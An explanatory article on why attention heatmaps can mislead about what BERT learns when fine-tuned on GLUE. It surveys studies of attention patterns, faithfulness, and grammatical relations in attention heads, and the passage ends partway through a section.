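# How attention heatmaps can mislead about what BERT models learn when fine-tuned on GLUE

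## How BERT is fine-tuned on GLUE and how its attention is drawn

BERT is a neural network that takes in a text and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark). Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, then trained copies of it further on particular tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. In each layer, a BERT model updates its vectors by blending those of different tokens in proportions that it computes for each text, called attention weights. An attention heatmap shows these weights as a table of coloured cells, usually darker for larger weights. The words of the text run along both edges, so the table looks like a record of which words the model used.

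In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer, the design that BERT follows, and thought that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Many papers on BERT have since printed attention heatmaps. These can easily mislead readers into believing that a model relies on adjectives, say, or on negation, because a large weight describes only one step in a long computation, and the prediction comes at the end of it.

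BERT-type encoders are still used in production for search and document classification because they are fast and cheap to run, as *moBERTo* (2026) notes. According to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), most new versions for particular languages start from ModernBERT, a redesign that accepts 8,192 tokens instead of BERT's 512.

### The GLUE tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Eight of them are relevant here. The ninth, WNLI, is a tiny set of pronoun puzzles that Devlin and colleagues left out of BERT's average GLUE score because of faults in how it was built.

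| Task | Input | Output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,000 |
| CoLA | a sentence from the linguistics literature | grammatical or not | 8,500 |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | same meaning or not | 3,700 |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not | 364,000 |
| STS-B | two sentences | a similarity score | 7,000 |
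| MNLI | a premise and a hypothesis | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 393,000 |
| QNLI | a question and a sentence from Wikipedia | sentence contains the answer or not | 105,000 |
| RTE | a premise and a hypothesis | entailment or not | 2,500 |

Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. STS-B is the only GLUE task whose label is a number rather than a class. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes a scale from 0, for a pair with nothing in common, to 5, for a pair with the same meaning, such as "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". Wang and colleagues put the bottom of the scale at 1, which does not match the source. An explanation of an STS-B output has to account for a score of, say, 3.8 rather than 2, without a rival class to compare that score with.

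### One sentence through BERT-base

The copy of SST-2 hosted by the company Hugging Face includes the sentence "that , in itself , is extraordinary ." with the label positive. Its five words and three punctuation marks make eight tokens. BERT's input format adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, so the model receives ten tokens. In a task with two texts, a [SEP] follows each one.

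Every token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, each 768 numbers long. One represents the token itself, one its position, and one whether it belongs to the first or second text. The two commas in the example therefore initially differ only in their position vectors.

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, 144 heads in all. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token *j*, including token *i* itself, and converts the results into shares with the softmax function:

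$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{64})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, ten in the example, and α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight that token *j* receives when the head updates token *i*. The head's output for token *i*, *o*<sub>i</sub>, is a weighted sum of the value vectors. Dividing by √64 keeps the scores small, because the softmax barely responds to training when scores are very large. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

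Two properties of this formula can make a heatmap misleading. First, the weights in a row always sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere, often on [SEP]. Second, token *j* adds α<sub>ij</sub> times *v*<sub>j</sub> to the output, but a heatmap shows only α<sub>ij</sub>.

The layer then joins the token's 12 head outputs into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's previous vector through a residual connection. Layer normalisation rescales the sum. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, expanding its vector to 3,072 numbers and shrinking it back to 768, followed by another residual connection and normalisation. None of these steps appear in an attention map. The residual connection lets a token keep much of its old content even when its attention weight on itself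 is near zero in every head.

Eleven more layers repeat the procedure with their own parameters, each working on vectors that the earlier layers have already mixed. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, which Devlin and colleagues call *C*, and ignores the other nine, so "extraordinary" can affect the answer only by changing *C*. The classifier computes softmax(*CW*<sup>T</sup>), where *W* is a matrix with one row per label, to get the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

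### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. For masked-word prediction, they chose 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced a chosen token with a [MASK] symbol 80% of the time, replaced it with a random word 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the other 10%. They then trained the model to predict the original token from the words on both sides. For next-sentence prediction, they gave the model two stretches of text and trained it to predict, from the final [CLS] vector, whether the second followed the first. The second stretch was the true continuation in half the cases and came from elsewhere in the corpus in the rest.

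Both special tokens were thus present throughout pre-training, and all 144 heads had learned some way of distributing weight before fine-tuning on GLUE began. For SST-2, fine-tuning adds only the two rows of *W*, which contain 1,536 parameters, to the 110 million already in BERT-base. Training then adjusts all of these parameters, so any head's map may change.

Fine-tuning updates BERT far fewer times than pre-training does. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained it with a million updates on batches of 256, then fine-tuned it with three passes over each task's data in batches of 32, or about 6,300 updates for SST-2 and about 230 for RTE. The fine-tuning objective depends only on the label and has no term that rewards an attention head for putting weight on the words that determine the correct label. BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2 this way, but many different distributions of attention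 are compatible with that accuracy.

A fine-tuned model may have learned a striking pattern in its heatmap from film reviews during fine-tuning, or from Wikipedia during pre-training. The heatmap looks the same in either case, so telling the two sources apart requires at least the pre-trained model's heatmap for the same input.

### Ways of drawing the weights

The ten-token example produces 144 maps of 100 weights each, or 14,400 weights in total. That is too many to read one by one, so published pictures show a selection or a summary.

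The simplest choice is to draw one head. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented BertViz, a widely used tool that draws lines between two columns of tokens, with heavier lines for larger weights. A second view shows every head of every layer as a thumbnail, so that a user can look for interesting ones. One of Vig's examples comes from GPT-2, a Transformer that generates text. After a sentence in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, one head gives "nurse" a large weight in the row for "She", and gives "doctor" more weight in the row for "He". Vig concludes that the model may encode gender bias. The example does not establish that this head resolves pronouns or that the bias is located in it. Someone picked the head from many because its pattern was easy to read, and the picture leaves out other heads that might do the same thing with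 less readable patterns. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies, warn that the examples in such visualisations are often cherry-picked and should not be treated as definitive evidence.

Averaging the 12 maps of a layer, or all 144, avoids having to choose a single map. The rows still sum to 1, and the result looks like the overall focus of the layer, but it can hide large differences between heads. If one head gives "extraordinary" a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.093, slightly less than the 0.1 the word would get if every head spread its weight evenly over the ten tokens. A plain average also counts all heads equally, while the learned matrix that combines their outputs may not.

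Other heatmaps average over inputs. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the seven GLUE tasks in the table other than CoLA. For each head, they added up the attention weight that one kind of token, such as nouns or negation words, received from all the tokens in an input, divided the sum by the input's length, and averaged the results over many examples. This produces a grid for each kind of token, with one cell per head. A dark cell in the noun grid describes a head's tendency over a dataset. Calling it a "noun head" can mislead, because the head may behave quite differently on the sentence whose prediction someone wants explained.

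Readers who want to explain a prediction usually look at the [CLS] row in the last layer, because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector and this row gives the proportions in which the last layer's heads mixed the other tokens into it. The row seldom gives a clear ranking of the words by importance, although it is natural to read it that way. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the pre-trained model on passages of up to 128 tokens and found that the last layer's weights from [CLS] had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, about as diffuse as an even split over 49 tokens. In the fine-tuned models of Kovaleva and colleagues, the largest weights in this row went to [SEP] or to punctuation. Even a clear ranking would cover only one of the twelve layers. By the last layer, the vector in the column headed "extraordinary" also contains information from other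 words, and information from other tokens has been added to the [CLS] vector since the first layer.

### Three claims that a heatmap may have to carry

A head in the last layer might give "extraordinary" a weight of 0.4, the largest in the [CLS] row.

The heatmap is enough to show where the head's weight falls. On this input, the head multiplies the value vector at that position by 0.4 when computing its output for [CLS]. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" in this sense, because the weight measures how much one token counts in computing another token's next vector.

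A researcher may also want to claim that the head's weights correlate with some linguistic information, in this case that they pick out evaluative adjectives. Testing this requires many sentences, not just one, with the adjectives marked by a person, a count of how often the head's largest weight lands on an adjective so marked, and a comparison with a crude rule such as always choosing the previous word. Even a close match would not show whether the rest of the network uses the head. Rogers and colleagues repeat Tenney and colleagues' remark that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used".

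Most readers want to know what the prediction depends on, in this case whether the model predicted "positive" because of "extraordinary". To find out, someone has to test whether the probability of "positive" drops when the review contains a different word there, or when the head puts its weight elsewhere. A heatmap can't show this because it records a single run, and the test requires changing the input or the model and running it again. Vig finds uses for BertViz but grants that attention may have limited value in explaining individual predictions.

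### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are often confused in discussions of heatmaps. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A map with its darkest cell on "extraordinary" is very plausible because a person asked to justify the label would point to the same word, but that agreement is not evidence that the map is faithful.

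They imagine a system that colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with odd-looking maps, yet the colours would have nothing to do with how the model decided. The researchers therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not ask people whether an explanation looks good, or score it against words that people have marked as important. As an example of high stakes, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the reasons.

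Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant than others, which can be tested, for instance, by erasing the parts marked as relevant. They point out that such tests assume the parts contribute independently of one another, but they do not endorse this assumption. Another positive SST-2 sentence from Hugging Face shows the problem with it: "by no means a great movie , but it is a refreshingly forthright one ." The word "great" is praise on its own but the opposite after "by no means", and a single score for "great" cannot express that.

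Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness "will likely never be found", because no explanation simpler than the model will match it on every input. They call instead for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but fail on question answering, so heatmaps that did well on SST-2 would still need to be tested on QNLI.

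## Surveys of attention patterns before and after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues compared the attention maps of pre-trained BERT-base with those of seven fine-tuned copies. They left out CoLA because human performance on it is only 66.4, which they attributed to problems with its methodology.

### Five recurring patterns

The same few shapes kept turning up in the maps of both kinds of model. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted them into five types:

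| Type | Shape on the map | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | dark columns | mainly to [CLS] and [SEP], from most tokens |
| Diagonal | a dark diagonal line | to the previous or next token |
| Vertical + diagonal | both | to special tokens and neighbours |
| Block | dark squares | to tokens in the same text, in tasks with two texts |
| Heterogeneous | no fixed shape | varies with the input |

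They suspected that the first three types come from pre-training, and that block and heterogeneous maps might reflect grammar or meaning. To estimate how common each type is, they labelled about 400 maps from the fine-tuned models by hand, marking 30% as vertical. They then trained a small image-recognition network to assign the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed cases). They mention no separate test set, so the network may make more errors on new maps. Finally, they ran it on the maps from up to 1,000 validation examples per task.

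Heterogeneous maps made up between 32% (MRPC) and 61% (QQP) of the total. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond adjacency and special tokens. The true share could be much lower, because "heterogeneous" is a leftover category. The network classifies maps by shape, without using the words along their edges, so it would give the same label to a head that links verbs to their objects and to one whose weights follow no linguistic rule. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for one family of semantic relations in the pre-trained model, only 2 of the 144 heads stood out. *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article in The Gradient, also reports that the heads that survive when researchers prune BERT for a task are not especially likely to have potentially interpretable patterns.

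The bound does not apply to grammatical relations between adjacent words. In English, a verb is usually near its subject, so a head that always attends to the previous word will often attend to a grammatically related word by chance. Kovaleva and colleagues had this problem when they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, because all their candidates had diagonal attention maps.

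Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, measured this overlap by allowing a head to have several roles. For each role, they listed the tokens that should receive weight: nearby tokens for a local head, grammatically related ones for a syntactic head, and [CLS] and [SEP] for a delimiter head. They divided the mean weight on those tokens by the mean weight on all tokens in the input, and assigned the role only if a significance test on 1,000 inputs showed that the average ratio exceeded 3. In models fine-tuned on QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2, on average 71% of the syntactic heads were also local.

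On average, 73% of all heads were delimiter heads, and only 9% had no role. However, a delimiter head can still put most of its weight on ordinary words and punctuation. In an input of 40 tokens, the mean weight is 0.025, so a head passes the threshold if it gives slightly more than 0.075 to each of three special tokens, which leaves more than three quarters of its weight for the other tokens.

### Comparing the maps before and after fine-tuning

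To measure the effect of fine-tuning, Kovaleva and colleagues gave the same input to the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model. For each head, they wrote out the weights of both maps as two long lists and computed their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}$$

Here *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* before fine-tuning, and *B*<sub>ij</sub> is the corresponding weight afterwards. The score is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for maps that put nearly all their weight in different cells. The researchers averaged the scores over each task's validation examples, using a random sample of 1,000 for the larger tasks.

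On six of the seven tasks, the last two layers changed the most. QQP was the exception, and the paper does not explain why. Its large training set cannot be the whole reason, since MNLI has more examples and its last two layers still changed the most.

Studies with other models and measures also find the largest changes in the later layers. In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) used BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and treated each row of an attention map as a probability distribution. They found that fine-tuning on SST-2, MRPC and MNLI changed attention drastically in the last layers but not much in the lower and middle ones. *Attention on Multiword Expressions* (2025) covers BERT-type models in several languages and reports that attention to idioms and similar fixed phrases changes most in the higher layers.

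Kovaleva and colleagues set their result beside the models' scores on the validation data:

| Task | Pre-trained only | Fine-tuned from random parameters | Fine-tuned from pre-trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 31.6 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| STS-B | 33.1 | 2.9 | 82.7 |
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| QQP | 60.9 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| QNLI | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| MNLI | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |

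The paper calls all of these scores accuracies, although STS-B has numerical labels and researchers normally score it by correlation. Fine-tuning the pre-trained model raised the scores by 35.9 points on average. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode task-specific features that account for the gain, and that earlier layers hold more basic information.

### Do the last two layers hold what the model learned?

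This conclusion may be partly right, but it does not follow from the maps and the scores. The 35.9-point gain reflects more than changes in attention. The pre-trained model scored near chance on SST-2, and on MRPC it identified none of the pairs with the same meaning. One would expect such results from a classifier that has not yet learned which outputs correspond to which labels. Some of the gain must come from learning that correspondence, which does not require any attention head to change its weights.

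Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of which changes matter, because it multiplies weights and so depends mostly on the largest ones. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.91 in every row of the map for "that , in itself , is extraordinary ." and gives the other nine tokens 0.01 each. If fine-tuning raises the weight of "extraordinary" to 0.10 and lowers that of [SEP] to 0.82, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps is 0.994. If it swaps the weights of [SEP] and the full stop, the similarity drops to 0.02. Yet the first change could be crucial for classifying sentiment, while the second might not affect the prediction. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Hao and colleagues used, has a similar weakness. It ranges from 0 for identical rows to 0.69 for rows with no overlap, and the tenfold increase for "extraordinary" gives a divergence of only 0.02.

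Fine-tuning can also change what a layer computes without altering its attention map. It might change the matrix that produces the value vectors, so that "extraordinary" contributes different information at the same attention weight, or it might change the feed-forward network that processes the result.

Conversely, a head's attention map can change even when the head itself has learned almost nothing. A head in layer 12 computes its queries and keys from vectors that have passed through eleven other layers, so small changes in those layers can add up to a large change in its attention weights. *DeformAr* (2025) gives some evidence of this. In models fine-tuned to find names in Arabic and English text, the attention patterns shifted significantly, but the parameters that produce queries, keys and values stayed relatively stable.

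Some of the change in the last layers may not be necessary for the task. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of BERT-large with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. On SST-2 and MNLI, the two copies had similar attention patterns in the lower and middle layers but different ones in the last layers. On MRPC, the copies already diverged at the ninth of the 24 layers. A reader who compares one pre-trained map with one fine-tuned map cannot tell which differences would reappear in a second run.

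Experiments that freeze parts of the model give better evidence of where it learns. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) froze the lower layers of BERT-base and fine-tuned only the rest. Accuracy on MNLI did not drop significantly until the frozen part reached the last two layers. Changes in those layers are therefore enough for MNLI, which agrees with Kovaleva and colleagues. But the experiment freezes or trains whole layers, including the value matrices and feed-forward networks, so it does not isolate the effect of attention. Merchant and colleagues also suggest that the top layers may change most partly because they are closest to the output, where the training signal is strongest. When they removed upper layers, a model with only three attention layers did comparably well on MNLI.

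Hao and colleagues reset individual layers of fine-tuned models to their pre-trained parameters. Resetting any of the lowest layers, up to about the tenth, had little effect on the model's final vectors, but resetting a middle or late layer changed them noticeably. Attention in the middle layers had hardly changed during fine-tuning, so much of what those layers learned is probably in parts of the model that attention heatmaps don't show.

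Pande and colleagues found that, across the last four layers, fine-tuning mainly reduced the weight on [SEP], while the weight on [CLS] stayed about the same. This reduction fits the view of Clark and colleagues that a head puts weight on [SEP] when it has nothing useful to collect. In tasks with two texts, heads gave more weight to tokens in the same text as the token being updated, but didn't favour any particular grammatical relation. A large change in an attention map from these layers may therefore mean only that weight has moved off [SEP] and spread over many words.

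### The search for stripes on meaningful words

Of the patterns in attention heatmaps, readers most often take the vertical stripe for a sign of importance. A stripe in the column for "not" in an entailment model's heatmap, for example, would seem to show that the model had learned to use negation. Kovaleva and colleagues expected to find such stripes and searched for them on nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words.

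The researchers scored each head by the average attention weight that a given kind of word receives across an input. If a sentence contained several words of that kind, they used only the one with the highest average, and they skipped sentences that had none. They counted a pattern as learned only if it was stronger after fine-tuning than in the pre-trained model.

They did find some increases for nouns and direct objects on MRPC, RTE and QQP, and for negation words on QNLI. But these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP], which accounted for nearly all the stripes. On every task, heads in earlier layers tended to favour [CLS], and heads in later layers tended to favour [SEP]. The researchers therefore concluded that stripes generally come from pre-training rather than from "task-specific linguistic reasoning".

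Two other studies support this conclusion. Clark and colleagues studied BERT before any fine-tuning and found heads that concentrate on special tokens or on tokens at a fixed distance. Pande and colleagues found that the roles of heads in the first eight layers hardly change during fine-tuning. So if a heatmap of a randomly chosen head in a fine-tuned model shows a stripe on [SEP] or a diagonal line, the safest assumption is that the pattern was there before fine-tuning.

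Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned models from random parameters, but they report only those models' scores. The attention maps would have allowed a more direct test of whether the stripes on [SEP] come from pre-training. If these maps also had the stripes, then training on the task alone could produce them, and their presence in pre-trained BERT would not fully explain their presence after fine-tuning.

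Fine-tuning may leave a head's attention map unchanged because the head is already useful for the task, or because it makes no difference to it. Merchant and colleagues found the same ambiguity in BERT's vectors. They trained small classifiers to read grammatical information from the vectors before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, and accuracy in recognising parts of speech barely changed (97.5 before, 97.4 after). They point out that models often ignore such information when making predictions, even though it is still available.

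The stripe test can also miss attention to meaningful words. For example, in a 20-token sentence where "not" applies to three words, a head might give "not" a weight of 0.8 in the rows for those three words and zero in the others. The average weight on "not" would then be 0.12. A head that gives [SEP] 0.6 in every row would score 0.6, even though the first head's attention is far more specific. The list of 17 negation words also leaves out "no", so the test would detect no negation in the SST-2 sentence that begins "by no means a great movie".

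Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, measured how well individual attention heads identify the scope of a negation, meaning the words it applies to. They used texts in which people had marked each negation word and its scope. They counted a head as placing a word within the scope if the largest weight in that word's row of the attention matrix fell on the negation word. In pre-trained BERT-base, the fourth head of layer 8 had the highest F1, 53.8 out of 100.

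They then fine-tuned the model to predict the scope of negation. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies to predict labels they had arbitrarily assigned to words. The best head's F1 rose to an average of 67.7 after training on negation, but was 53.1 after the control task. The average F1 over all 144 heads rose from 9.0 to 11.1 after training on negation, but was 9.0 after the control task. The largest gains came in layers 6 to 10, not in the last two.

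Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen attention to negation in BERT-base if the task depends directly on negation. Kovaleva and colleagues found only a negligible increase on QNLI, but this probably has more to do with QNLI, and with averaging over whole columns, than with a general limit on what attention can learn. The result doesn't extend to BERT-large, which improved no more on the negation task than on the control. Zhao and Bethard also note that they did not examine the value vectors, which are more directly tied to the model's decisions.

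*A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware* (2024) reports that attention shifts towards function words after fine-tuning on CoLA and towards content words after fine-tuning on SST-2. These shifts are compatible with the stripe test, because a small average increase in attention may not produce a visible stripe.

### The [CLS] row of the last layer

Most of the stripe test covers attention weights from all tokens in all layers, but the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the [CLS] row of the last layer, to see whether nouns, verbs, negation words and the other token types receive more weight there.

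On MRPC, SST-2, QQP and MNLI, the largest weights in this row went to [SEP]. For the exceptions, STS-B, RTE and QNLI, the researchers inspected maps by hand and found the largest weights on punctuation, which they consider similar to [SEP] in a sense. No word class received the largest weights on any of the seven tasks.

Someone who checks the last-layer [CLS] row of an SST-2 model to see which adjective decided the label will usually find that [SEP] has the highest weight. Some people hide the special tokens and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If [SEP] has a weight of 0.90, "extraordinary" 0.04 and the other eight tokens, including [CLS], 0.0075 each, rescaling raises "extraordinary" to 0.43. It then looks dominant, although it received only 4% of the head's weight.

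The result is an average over many examples, so the row may still single out a decisive word in some sentences.

### Whether small weights can matter

The weights on negation are "negligible" in the heatmap, but their effect on the model is not necessarily small, because each token adds its weight times its value vector to the head's output. If "not" has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 20, it adds a vector of length 1.0. If [SEP] has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.5, it adds a vector of length only 0.4.

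The direction of a contribution to the final [CLS] vector matters as well as its length. In a task with two labels, the classifier's decision depends only on where that vector falls along the direction given by the difference between the two labels' rows of *W*. A short contribution along this direction can change the answer, while a long one at right angles to it has no effect. Small attention weights can also add up, since a word may receive some weight from every head in every layer.

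Researchers have removed many small attention weights with little loss of accuracy. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) reports that up to 80% of attention weights, those closest to zero, can be set to zero without retraining or loss of accuracy. *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that BERT keeps competitive scores on MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 and STS-B after losing more than half of its attention weights, though fewer could be removed on RTE, MRPC and CoLA.

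These results make it unlikely that BERT depends on its many near-zero attention weights, but they do not show whether it depends on the weight given to a word like "not". If a model keeps the largest 20% of its attention weights, a row of 40 tokens keeps eight on average, so a negation word ranked fifth, behind [CLS], [SEP] and two commas, would keep its weight. Average accuracy could also stay the same while the predictions for a few negated sentences flip.

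The effect of removing attention weights also depends on the layer. Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022), in *Breaking BERT*, blocked attention between most pairs of tokens, choosing the pairs by criteria such as distance or syntax rather than by attention weight. Blocking at least 78% of connections had little effect in later layers but significantly reduced performance when done throughout the network. The details of the last few maps may therefore matter less to the prediction than those of earlier maps, which people miss if they look only at the final [CLS] row.

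### Following attention back from [CLS]

*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visualisation tool that covers all the layers but keeps only the attention that could feed the final [CLS] vector. The tool starts with the last layer's [CLS] row and selects every token to which at least one head gives a weight above a user-set threshold. It then applies the same rule to each selected token's row one layer down, and so on to the first layer. It draws the layers as rings around [CLS] and uses different colours for attention in the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model or both.

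The tool also gives each word an influence score by counting heads. A head that passes the threshold for a word counts fully in the last layer, half in the layer before, a quarter in the one before that, and so on. The tool then divides the sum by the number of layers. If four heads pass the threshold in the last layer and six in the layer before, the word's score over these two layers is (4 + 0.5 × 6) / 2 = 3.5.

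DeRose and colleagues compared pre-trained and fine-tuned models on RTE, QNLI and MRPC and found differences that look relevant to the tasks. One MRPC example pairs two sentences about the racehorse Funny Cide that differ in meaning. The pre-trained model's [CLS] row tends to favour phrases found in both sentences, such as "funny cide" and "triple crown". In the fine-tuned model, attention runs from "looking to" in the second sentence back to "solid chance to" in the first, which is where the sentences differ. In a QNLI example with the answer "more than 50%", their tool traces attention from the answer back to "what" and then to the rest of the question. On RTE, the pre-trained model mostly attends to nouns, while the fine-tuned one attends more to the verbs and prepositions that relate them.

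These examples are consistent with the finding that [SEP] receives the most weight in the last-layer [CLS] row on MRPC. Kovaleva and colleagues asked which tokens have the largest average weight in a single layer. Attention Flows includes every token above the threshold, even those with much less weight than [SEP], and follows attention through earlier layers. Fine-tuning may well leave the dominant stripes in place and change the smaller weights between them.

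The tool does not show that the highlighted words influenced the prediction, because it uses only attention weights and ignores value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward networks. It counts a weight just above the threshold as much as one of 0.9, and drops a weight just below it along with everything that leads to it. The researchers did not remove "solid chance to" and check whether the model still rejected the paraphrase. Their user study, with three language-processing researchers and seven people recruited online, mainly tested whether the tool was usable and its pictures made sense. The online participants thought the fine-tuned model attended better to relevant details, and one called the pre-trained model "gibberish-ish all the way", but they were judging how plausible the attention patterns looked, which does not establish that the patterns faithfully reflect how the model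 makes predictions.

DeRose and colleagues acknowledge that the tool shows one example at a time and offers little help in choosing examples or checking whether a pattern holds across many. Their comparison also uses only one fine-tuned model per task. Two MRPC runs with different random seeds can differ in attention in well over half of BERT-large's layers, so the path from "looking to" to "solid chance to" might not appear in a second run that makes the same prediction.

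## Matching attention to word classes and grammatical relations

The best case for interpreting attention linguistically comes from grammar, because researchers can compare an attention head's patterns with grammatical relations that people have marked in text. Clark and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT-base on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, whose annotations link each word to the word it depends on and name the relation. In "she won a prize", for example, "prize" depends on "won" as its direct object, and "a" depends on "prize" as its determiner.

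The researchers treated each of the 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. For a given word, the classifier picks the other word with the largest attention weight in that word's row, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. They tested every head in both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends on and the reverse, and reported the best head for each relation. For comparison, they used a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, and chose the best distance for each relation.

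| Relation | Example | Best head (% correct) | Fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "a" in "a prize" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "prize" in "won a prize" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" in "was filmed" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | "sink" in "in the sink" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | "great" in "great movie" | 75.6 | 68.3 |
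| Noun modifying a noun | "film" in "film review" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | "she" in "she won" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The tenth attention head in layer 8 finds the verb for 86.8% of direct objects. Always choosing the word at a fixed distance from the object is right at most 40.0% of the time, because the number of words between a verb and its object varies ("won a prize", "won a very small prize"). BERT's pre-training data had no grammatical labels, so the model must have learned this pattern from plain text. Another head finds what a noun or pronoun refers back to with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based program.

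Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine the attention weights of all the heads with fixed word vectors. It found the right word for 77% of dependencies, compared with 58% for a classifier that had only word vectors and the distances between words. The figure was 30% when the attention maps came from a BERT whose layers had random parameters. Pre-trained attention maps therefore contain a good deal of information about English grammar, although it is spread over many heads.

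For nouns that modify nouns, however, the best head beats a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance by only 0.2 points. A dark cell linking "film" to "review" is not evidence that a head responds to grammar, because a head that always attended to the next word would produce the same cell.

The accuracies also cover only words that stand in the relation, so they don't show how often the object head links a word to a verb when that word is not an object. In the examples Clark and colleagues inspected, non-nouns mostly attended to [SEP] in this head, which suggests that it is selective, but they give no count. Zhao and Bethard counted both kinds of error for their best negation head in pre-trained BERT-base. Of the words the head placed within the scope of a negation, 76.2% belonged there, but it found only 41.5% of those that did. Its F1 of 53.8 is not far above the 50.7 from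 placing every word in the scope.

Clark and colleagues study attention heads to find out what BERT has learned, not to explain its predictions. They consider a head whose attention matches a grammatical relation an important finding even if the model does not always use that head for a task.

### Grammar or distance?

In the Wall Street Journal text, the word after a subject is its verb 45.5% of the time, so a head that always attends to the next word will look like a subject–verb head in almost half of all cases. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for such heads and found only diagonal maps. They suggest studying languages with free word order or with the verb at the end, where grammatically related words should be adjacent less often.

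Another solution is to leave out links between neighbouring words. Kovaleva and colleagues did this when they tested pre-trained BERT-base on FrameNet, a database in which annotators have marked the roles that go with a word, such as the buyer, the seller and the goods for "sell". The researchers kept 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. For each head, they took the largest weight between any pair of linked tokens in each sentence and averaged these weights over the sentences.

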